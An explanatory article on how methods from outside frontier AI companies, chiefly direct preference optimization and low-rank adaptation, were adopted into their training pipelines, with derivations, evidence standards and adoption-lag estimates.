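# How methods from outside the frontier AI developers entered their training pipelines

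## What counts as adoption, and how it can be known

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and in China DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. They all do their own research, but they also use methods first published by people at universities, nonprofits or other companies, or by people working alone. A few outside methods are now routine in the largest models. Many others had good published results, but no frontier developer is known to use them.

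### The pipeline

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a company adjusts until the model predicts text well. The European Open Source AI Index divides this work into at least two phases. The developer first builds a base model, which generates text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and then fine-tunes it into a chatbot. A commercial developer's full pipeline is longer, and a new method can enter at any point in it.

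- Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. A new method could replace a piece of the architecture (the layout of the computation), the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters at each step), the data filter, or the software that spreads the work over thousands of chips.
- Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant by means of example answers, preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. A new method could replace the training objective or the source of the feedback.
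- In evaluation, the developer's staff and sometimes outsiders measure what the model can do and how it misbehaves. A new method would be a new test, or a better way of running an old one.
- In deployment, the developer runs the model for its users and may let customers adapt it. A new method could make either of these cheaper.
- Monitoring means watching the deployed model for misuse and malfunction, and a new method could replace the detector.

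People who work on models tend to favour one point of entry over the others. *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (Raffel, 2025) describes one camp that treats the data as fixed and looks for cleverer architectures and training methods, and another that expects most improvement to come from better filtering and rephrasing of the pretraining data. Researchers in every camp usually compare a new method with an existing one, called the baseline. A drop-in method can replace the baseline without changes to the rest of the pipeline.

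### Adoption and its four kinds

A method is outside-originated if the people who first described it publicly did not then work for the developer that later used it. Adoption is the documented use of such a method to train, test, monitor or customise a model that the developer released. Citations, internal trials and papers in which a developer's staff try the method on a small research model do not count. The adoption lag is the time from the first public description to the first documented adoption.

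The demands of adopting a method differ greatly between training, testing, monitoring and customisation. A company that changes its optimizer risks an expensive training run. Adding an outside benchmark to its tests leaves the model unchanged, and the company can drop the benchmark next time. A monitoring method has to be cheap to run and seldom wrong because it runs on live traffic, but the developer can replace it without retraining anything. Customisation is the easiest of the four to misread. If a developer offers its customers a fine-tuning method, the method is in commercial use on the developer's models, but that doesn't show how the developer trained them.

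### Who is outside

Researchers in this field change employers often, so we classify a method by where its author worked when she published it. If a student publishes an optimizer, and a developer hires her and uses it a year later, the method still counts as outside-originated. (Muon's creator joined OpenAI in this way after publishing that optimizer.) Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) had to correct an error of this kind in *Who is leading in AI?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch. The bibliographic database OpenAlex credited AlexNet, a famous 2012 image-recognition paper, to OpenAI because it held a version republished in 2017, by which time one author, Ilya Sutskever, had moved there. The original had no industry affiliation, and they removed the entry by hand. When a developer hires the researcher along with adopting the method, though, the lag between publication and use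 is poor evidence of how quickly companies act on a stranger's work.

Partner companies raise a similar doubt. Microsoft and OpenAI announced a partnership in 2019. A method from Microsoft's researchers is outside-originated with respect to OpenAI, since its authors had a different employer, but the two firms may have shared results before publication. Google's AI labs and DeepMind, by contrast, had the same parent company, Alphabet, before they merged in 2023. Cottier and colleagues treated them as separate because DeepMind had long run its own operations. That is sensible for comparing research groups, but a shared parent seems reason enough not to count a method that one lab took from the other as coming from outside.

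Some papers have authors from both inside and outside the adopting developer. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) reproduces Epoch's rule that a model is an industry–academia collaboration when at least 30% of its authors come from each side. Applied to methods, that rule would miss a single employee of the adopting developer among ten authors. It is safer to count a method as joint if even one author worked for the developer at the time.

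Sources sometimes disagree about which publication introduced a method. Pre-normalization is a small change to the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, that moves a rescaling step from the end of each layer to the beginning. Cottier and colleagues traced it to a 2019 paper by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli, but the Megatron-LM paper, which describes an Nvidia training system, cited OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT for it. The choice of source changes which company gets credit and the date from which the lag is measured. Cottier and colleagues traced weight decay, a standard way to keep parameters small, to statistical work from 1943 and left the method off their list.

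### What counts as evidence

Developers disclose their methods in several kinds of document, and these deserve unequal trust. In rough order of strength:

1. Published weights and configuration files. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and inspect its architecture, without taking the developer's word for it.
2. Technical reports, in which a developer gives its own account of how it built a model. For an optimizer or a post-training objective there is usually nothing better.
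3. System cards, in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. These are the main source for testing and monitoring.
4. Product documentation, which settles what customers can do with a model and little else.
5. Statements by staff in talks, interviews and posts. They are often the only source on a closed model, and they count only where the speaker names both the method and a released model.

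Alibaba's Qwen3 shows how the first two work together. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) compares Qwen3's code with that of Meta's Llama in transformers, Hugging Face's public collection of model code. The attention classes contain the code that lets a model draw on earlier words. Apart from an optional switch that is off by default, they differ only by a normalisation step called QK-norm, which adds two lines and changes two others. The code shows that the step is there, but finding out where Alibaba got it requires the technical report, which cites a 2023 paper.

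Similar code in two models is weaker evidence of adoption than it looks. Of the 48 language-model architectures that entered the library in 2025, 39 take at least two of their three core blocks from another model, most often Llama. But around 2024 the library's maintainers began writing new models as edits of older ones, so some of this overlap reflects their coding practice. Türkoğlu calls it code reuse rather than design influence.

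A model's weights also don't reveal many of the methods used to train it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and classified 13 of them as more efficient ways of doing mathematically equivalent operations. One is FlashAttention, an academic method that computes the same attention result while moving less data to and from a chip's memory. Inspecting the finished weights would not reveal that FlashAttention was used in training, nor would it reveal most changes of optimizer or data filter.

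Much therefore depends on technical reports, but a developer might present a borrowed part in them under a new name. Türkoğlu looked for this in a random sample of 40 reports and found five candidate cases, none of which hid the origin. The Falcon team, for example, called grouped-query attention "multigroup" but gave the usual name and the source in the same sentence. This is mildly reassuring, though the search covered only the passages that two language models had flagged.

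Only one of the 40 reports gives the data mixture, the number of training tokens and the compute together. The reports are also much better evidence that a developer used a method than that the method helped. They contain 73 claims of architectural or training novelty, and 19 include a controlled comparison with and without the new part. Language models coded these claims too, and a third model had to settle 33 of the 73, so the figures should be treated as approximate.

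A system card may establish that a developer ran an outside benchmark but leave open whether the developer ran it as its creators intended. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies run many evaluations on their flagship models but often give limited insight into the methods and too little detail for others to reproduce the results.

### Why every lag is an upper limit

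Closed developers, who sell access to their models but keep the weights private, have disclosed less and less about how they train them. In 2023 TIME reported, citing that year's *State of AI* report, that OpenAI had declined to share any useful information about GPT-4's architecture, and that Google and Anthropic had made similar decisions about their own models. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems.

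Suppose a university group publishes a method in May 2023. A closed developer starts using it that September without disclosing this, and an open-weight developer describes it in a technical report in April 2024. The recorded lag is eleven months, but the true lag is four. Undisclosed use can only make the true lag shorter, so the recorded lag is an upper limit. This assumes a fixed starting date, since an earlier first paper would lengthen both lags. Even for open-weight developers, the recorded lag is slightly too long, because a company trains a model before it publishes the report.

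Some methods that the industry seems to have passed over may also be in use, because outsiders can't tell a method that only closed developers use from one that nobody uses.

For the same reason, the known adoptions are concentrated among open-weight developers, and what is known about OpenAI's architecture comes mainly from gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025. Open-weight developers are not necessarily open about other matters. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies out of 100 for transparency, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30, below the overall mean of about 41. These companies disclose little about matters the index covers, such as training data, labour, computing and the effects of use, but they do publish their weights and describe their methods, which a history of adoption needs.

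The mean was down from 58 a year earlier, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the index changed its indicators. Some companies did, however, stop disclosing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

### Earlier counts

Cottier and colleagues made an early attempt to count adoptions. They took a list of innovations from a survey of large language models and traced each to its earliest publication. They then went through the papers on the ten largest publicly documented language models, by training compute, as of June 2023, and counted each use of an innovation in a model as one adoption. Twenty-six innovations had both an industry affiliation and at least one adoption. They credited 55 adoptions to Google (excluding DeepMind), 19 to OpenAI and 13 to Meta.

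Those totals come from 14 Google innovations, five from OpenAI and three from Meta. Innovations from each of the three companies reached about four of the ten models on average, so Google leads because it has more entries on the list. The number of entries depends on how the work is divided into separate innovations. Three of the 26 (the general Transformer, its encoder-decoder form and its sinusoidal position embeddings) come from one 2017 Google paper. The study calls its choices "somewhat arbitrary" and asks readers to treat this part of the work with particular caution.

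The count also combines companies' use of their own inventions with use by others. Google's total includes its own use, because its PaLM is among the ten models. None of the ten was OpenAI's, so other companies made all 19 adoptions credited to OpenAI.

Cottier and colleagues were comparing companies, so their published totals leave out innovations whose authors had only academic affiliations at the time of publication, such as the optimizer Adam. The totals therefore don't measure what universities contributed, though the full dataset, Epoch's *Origin and occurrence of LLM innovations* (2023), includes these innovations. The researchers also left out GPT-4, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 because there was too little public information about which innovations these models used. They dropped one technique, restarting a training run from an earlier checkpoint when the error spikes, because they suspected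 that many developers used it without reporting it.

Barnett's later catalogue, from 2025, does include academic work. In his appendix, he labels seven of the 36 innovations as academic, including FlashAttention, the AdamW optimizer and byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens. The rest came from companies, but not necessarily from the company that used them. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3, and the other 12 came from elsewhere. The outside share may be higher still because, as Barnett points out, developers are more likely to cite their own organisation's work.

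*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models) to academic institutions and 1,425 to companies. Seven in 36 looks low beside that volume, but the two figures don't give a success rate, because the papers cover the whole subject and Barnett looked only at pretraining in two model families. Pretraining is probably also where companies' advantage in computing matters most. Barnett left out closed models and post-training, the stage at which direct preference optimization, a method from Stanford, was adopted.

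## Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a post-training method in which a language model learns from pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* in May 2023. All six authors were at Stanford University, so the method came from outside every developer that later used it. DPO replaces two phases of an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

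### What DPO replaced

RLHF usually has three phases. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the pretrained model on examples of good answers. The resulting model gives a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call such a model a policy. The developer keeps a frozen copy of it, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for later comparison.

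In the second phase the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices and trains a reward model to predict them. This is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

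$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%.

In the third phase the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

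$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the trained model. It is zero when the trained and reference models are identical, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting apart. Without this penalty, the model could start producing kinds of answers on which the reward model is inaccurate, or produce only a few answers that score well.

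The standard algorithm for this phase is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate text throughout training while the reward model scores it. It can also be unstable. Developers often train another network to estimate how much reward to expect, which is itself hard to train.

### The derivation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can optimise the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

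First, find the best possible policy for a given reward. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

For each prompt, the quantity to minimise then equals $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one.

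Earlier researchers knew this formula but could do little with it, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. The second step avoids the problem by turning the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\ell^*(y) + \log Z(x)\big), \qquad \ell^*(y) = \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\ell^*(y)$ is a log-ratio that measures how much more probable the optimal policy makes an answer than the reference model does. The other term depends only on the prompt.

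The third step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model for both answers. Since only the difference between the rewards counts, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, it cancels. The fourth step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts its parameters until the recorded preferences are as likely as possible. That gives the DPO loss, in which $\ell_\theta$ is the same log-ratio with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$:

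$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

This loss has no separate penalty for drift. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the penalty is implicit in the use of the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, writing the reward as a log-ratio loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy, and every family of such functions has exactly one member in log-ratio form. This result concerns the optimum. With a limited set of preference pairs, DPO and PPO can still produce different models, and most of the later argument about DPO is about this difference.

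### A worked example

For example, with one pair and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$, because the model is identical to the reference before training and both log-ratios are zero. If training moves the preferred answer's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected answer's to −1, the model assigns them about 7.4 times and 0.37 times the probability that the reference does. The margin is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. This implies a 57% chance that the judge chooses the preferred answer, and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.554$.

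Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with a strength of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. In the example the strength falls from 0.050 to about 0.043, so pairs the model already ranks correctly count for less. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive objective without this weighting, the model's summaries degenerated into one repeated word.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the log-ratio were −1 for the preferred answer and −4 for the rejected one, the margin would still be 0.3 and the loss still 0.554, even though training would have made the preferred answer less probable. This happens in practice, and Meta later changed the loss partly because of it.

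A DPO training step needs only the probabilities that the model in training and a reference model assign to two existing answers, so the model in training doesn't have to generate any text. Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training starts, which halves peak memory use.

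### The evidence in the Stanford paper

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks. In the first, they trained GPT-2-large, a small model even then, to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO for the same amount of drift from the starting model, even when PPO was trained on the true reward.

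The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

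The dialogue results are weaker evidence. The researchers used preference data released by Anthropic. The only PPO model they had for comparison was a public one, and it did no better than the base model with any prompt they tried. So they compared DPO with using a reward model to pick the best of 128 answers, and DPO did about as well or better.

In mid-2023, frontier developers had reason to be interested in DPO but also to wait for more evidence. No experiment used a model larger than six billion parameters, and the researchers who proposed DPO had also set up the baseline. They left tests on much larger models to future work.

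### From Stanford to Llama 3

DPO took time to catch on. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert says that many groups were struggling in May 2023 to build open versions of RLHF, and that they took until about the autumn to find data and settings with which DPO worked. In *RLHF progress*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, he attributes much of the advance to lowering the learning rate, the number that sets how far each step moves the parameters. The models that succeeded used $5 \times 10^{-7}$, whereas practitioners generally start from about $3 \times 10^{-4}$.

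The default learning rate in the Stanford paper was already $10^{-6}$, only twice the rate that later worked. Anyone who followed the paper would have started near the right value, so the learning rate is probably not the whole explanation. Lambert suspected that a new dataset, UltraFeedback, also helped. He worked on Zephyr, the first prominent success, so this is a participant's account.

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, October 2023) described a model of the same name developed at Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models. The team started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, and used no human annotators. After supervised fine-tuning on about 200,000 generated conversations, they applied DPO to UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers written by language models and rated by GPT-4. The highest-rated answer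 became the preferred one, and one of the other three was picked at random as the rejected one.

Their training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 chips. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which had ten times as many parameters and had gone through RLHF, scored 6.86. Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models at mathematics and coding, and the team did not consider safety. But an outside group had shown that DPO worked on a current model at very low cost, and had released the code and data. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, soon used DPO on Tülu 2, a model with 70 billion parameters.

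Hugging Face is not a frontier developer, so Zephyr doesn't count as an adoption here. The French company Mistral is a better candidate. Its January 2024 paper, *Mixtral of Experts*, reports that the company made Mixtral Instruct by supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on paired feedback. The model was public by 22 December 2023, when its rating on a leaderboard based on human votes was 1121, just above GPT-3.5 Turbo (1117) and well below GPT-4 Turbo (1243). If Mistral counts as a frontier developer at that date, the adoption lag is eight months to the paper and about seven to the model.

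Meta certainly adopted DPO, and it documented its use in far more detail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published in July 2024, fourteen months after the Stanford paper, describes the post-training of a model with 405 billion parameters. Meta's researchers also tried on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which train on answers the model has just generated. They chose DPO because it needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. They give no figures with this claim, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference was or how much effort went into tuning PPO.

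Meta made two changes to the loss. The first was to leave out formatting tokens, the special markers that open and close a message. These tokens occur in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so DPO pushes their probability both up and down. The researchers suspected that this conflict made some models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

The second change deals with the problem in the worked example, where the preferred answer can become less probable while the loss falls. Meta added 0.2 times the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the preferred answer, which is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning:

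$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(y_w)$$

The extra term rises whenever the preferred answer becomes less probable. Meta took the idea from other researchers' work published earlier in 2024.

Meta used DPO in place of reinforcement learning but still trained a reward model, although avoiding one is a main attraction of DPO. For each prompt, the current model generated between 10 and 30 answers, and Meta added the one the reward model scored highest to the data for supervised fine-tuning. Meta repeated this cycle six times and collected new human preferences each time. For DPO it used mainly the latest batches of preferences, and only pairs in which the annotator had rated one answer "better" or "significantly better".

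| | Rafailov and colleagues | Tunstall and colleagues | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model trained with DPO | 6 billion parameters | 7 billion | 405 billion |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 (0.5 for summaries) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Source of the preferences | mostly existing public datasets | GPT-4 | human annotators, in six rounds |

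Meta's learning rate was twenty times Zephyr's. The two projects differed in many other ways, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but Zephyr's very low rate in 2023 was evidently not a general requirement. The value of $\beta$ carried over unchanged from the Stanford paper.

Lambert lists Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B among the other adopters. He also names SLiC-HF, an earlier method that similarly avoided reinforcement learning but was never widely adopted. He attributes this to a combination of factors and doesn't try to separate them.

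### OpenAI's customers

OpenAI offers DPO to customers as preference fine-tuning, which lets them adapt a model with pairs of preferred and non-preferred answers. OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* announced the feature and named DPO as the method behind it. The company added it to one of its code libraries on 17 December 2024, in the GitHub update *feat(api): new o1 and GPT-4o models + preference fine-tuning* (2024). Microsoft opened a preview for GPT-4o customers of its Azure cloud the same day, according to Muralidharan's *Announcing Public Preview of Direct Preference Optimization Capabilities with Azure OpenAI Service* (2024). The lag between the DPO paper and this kind of adoption was nineteen months.

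At launch, the feature supported one version each of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's own platform. VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens its most powerful model o1 up to third party developers* cites one early customer, Rogo AI, which builds assistants for financial analysts and reported an accuracy gain of more than 5% over ordinary fine-tuning. This figure deserves little weight because it comes from a partner in a product launch.

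OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for customers, recommends DPO where quality is subjective, as with tone or style, and advises against it for teaching a model entirely new tasks. It suggests starting with $\beta$ around 1, on a scale from 0 to 2, though its code example uses the researchers' value of 0.1. A high $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its old behaviour. In the worked example, the same log-ratios with a $\beta$ of 1 would give a margin of 3 and a loss of about 0.05, leaving very little for further training to correct.

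OpenAI's adoption of DPO is documented only for customisation, and none of this shows that it used DPO to train GPT-4o or any other model of its own. Lambert writes in his textbook that people "in top labs" were getting great benefit from DPO, but he was not speaking as a member of OpenAI's staff and names no lab or model, so the remark does not meet the standard for staff statements set out earlier. He had guessed in his newsletter post that the biggest labs were "surely doing something more nuanced".

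### Objections to DPO

The most common objection is that DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, many of which came from other models, whereas PPO scores answers the model writes during training. As training changes the model, the recorded pairs may become less relevant to its actual mistakes, and the loss contains no information about answers missing from the data. Lambert gives this as a leading explanation for why methods like DPO might have a lower performance ceiling than reinforcement learning.

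Meta responded by collecting fresh pairs in every round. Other researchers went further with online DPO, in which the current model writes new answers during training and a judge compares them. Both approaches bring back some of the work that DPO was meant to avoid. Online DPO in particular requires new answers and new judgements during training, and producing these is much of what makes PPO demanding to run.

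It is also unclear how closely the answers must match the model in training. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3, of November 2024, and datasets from around that time suggested that some of the answers should come from the model itself. In 2025 the Allen Institute, for Olmo 3, and Hugging Face, for SmolLM3, independently chose pairs in which the preferred answer came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. This pairing is based on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than where they came from. In an example from Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, a model that solved 76.0% of a set of school mathematics problems reached 81.5% after DPO on weak data. If the hypothesis is correct, stale data is a smaller problem than critics of DPO supposed.

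A second objection is that DPO can make preferred answers less probable. Lambert writes that both answers typically become less probable, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability must move to other answers, and some researchers think it goes to ones that appear nowhere in the data. Meta's extra term is one remedy, and researchers have proposed several other changes to the loss. It is still not well known how much harm the effect does in practice.

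The evidence on whether PPO or DPO gives better models is mixed. Lambert accepts that online methods such as PPO can outperform plain DPO, while Meta found the reverse at a larger scale than most outsiders can test. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why such findings are hard to compare. Projects differ in their data, learning algorithms and evaluations all at once, so the effect of any one is hard to isolate. This applies to Meta's comparison, in which DPO had new human preferences in each round. The result is therefore weak evidence of how DPO performs on an old public dataset, the case critics usually have in mind. Lambert, who also co-authored *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, concludes in his textbook that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

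If he is right, a small loss of quality may be acceptable in a method that is much cheaper and easier to run. This would explain why companies adopted DPO without settling whether a well-tuned PPO could beat it.

### Reinforcement learning returns

Through 2024 researchers published many variants of DPO, such as SimPO, ORPO and IPO. By 2025 much of the excitement had moved to reinforcement learning, which developers were using to train models to reason at length about mathematics and code. A program can often check answers in these fields and score each new attempt automatically, so developers have less need for previously collected human comparisons.

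A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, each answer gets a reward, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If one of four answers is correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25. The update then makes the correct answer more probable and the other three less probable. GRPO still trains on the model's own answers, as PPO does, but it uses the group average instead of an extra network to estimate expected reward, which saves the compute that network would need.

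*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family for which DeepSeek also took its optimizer, Muon, from outside, describes a pipeline in two stages. DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each by supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then combines them into one model by on-policy distillation. The combined model, the student, writes its own answers, and training pulls its probabilities towards those of the specialists, its teachers:

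$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th specialist and $w_i$ is the weight DeepSeek gives it. The RLHF penalty uses the same divergence to keep a model near its starting point, whereas DeepSeek uses it to bring the student closer to good teachers. The student trains on text it has just written, so the objection about fixed data doesn't apply. DeepSeek credits on-policy distillation to 2024 and 2025 publications by other groups, so this method too seems to have come at least partly from outside. It replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks that DeepSeek had used for its previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

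DeepSeek now uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO even for tasks that a program can't check. The model judges answers against written rubrics, and DeepSeek trains this judging with reinforcement learning too. The company reports that this needs only a small number of human annotations.

Developers with smaller budgets still use DPO. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 both come with preference data for methods of this type, and Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with such methods, using preferences generated by models. In its 2025 guide, OpenAI reserves DPO for subjective qualities and offers customers reinforcement fine-tuning for tasks with measurable results. However, neither the Allen Institute nor Hugging Face is a frontier developer, and DeepSeek's pipeline does not show what the closed developers do.

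## Low-rank adaptation

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA is the best-known form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of methods that adapt a large model by training a small part of it or a small addition to it. Developers can combine LoRA with DPO or any other training objective.

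Full fine-tuning needs a lot of memory because the optimizer keeps extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. According to *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026), fully fine-tuning even a seven-billion-parameter model can require over 100 gigabytes. Storage is also a problem because every customised version is a complete copy of the model. One copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, takes 350 gigabytes, so a hundred versions would take 35 terabytes.

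Earlier efficient methods also had drawbacks. One inserted small trainable layers, called adapters, between the existing layers, which slowed the model because it had to run them in sequence with the existing ones. When Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium on a single short input, two adapter designs raised the time from 19.8 milliseconds to 23.9 and 25.8. Another method, prefix tuning, put trainable vectors in front of the prompt. This left less room for the task's text, and the method was difficult to optimise.

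### Two thin matrices

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, each of which multiplies a list of numbers to produce another list. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank, which the developer chooses, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The adapter therefore has $r(d+k)$ trainable numbers, compared with $dk$ in the original matrix.

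A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the original. $A$ reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and $B$ expands those 16 back to 4,096. This restricts the kinds of changes training can make, because everything the adapter does must pass through those 16 numbers.

Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. Their product is zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original. After training, the developer can add the product to $W_0$. The merged matrix has the same shape as $W_0$, so the model runs as fast as the original and avoids the delay that adapter layers cause.

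Hu and colleagues expected this to work because they thought adapting a model to a task changes its weights in only a few independent directions. They tested the idea on GPT-3. Full fine-tuning scored 73.8% on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, and 89.5% on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. LoRA scored 74.0% and 91.6% with 37.7 million trainable parameters. The WikiSQL difference is within the noise. LoRA also reduced training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

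Even adapters of rank 1 reached 73.4% on WikiSQL when the researchers attached them to two of the attention matrices in each layer. But these were narrow tasks, and the researchers did not expect a small rank to work for every task. They wrote that retraining the whole model could certainly do better if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining data.

### Many adapters on one server

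Merging is convenient for a single version, but it ties that copy of the model to one customer. A provider with many customers can keep the adapters separate instead. Because $W_0$ is the same for every customer, the server can do that multiplication for a whole batch of requests with one copy of the large model, then add each customer's small correction. In the example above, the correction adds 131,072 multiplications per token to the 16.8 million for $W_0$.

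Storage falls even more. At rank 4, on two matrices per layer, an adapter for GPT-3 takes 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared model. *LoRA* mentioned mixing several customers' adapters in one batch as a possibility. By 2025, standard serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang supported this, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company led by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati.

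### QLoRA

LoRA removes most of the extra numbers the optimizer stores, but the frozen model still has to fit in memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, University of Washington, 2023) reduced the memory needed by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The software converts the weights back to 16 bits for each multiplication and trains only the adapters, which stay at 16 bits.

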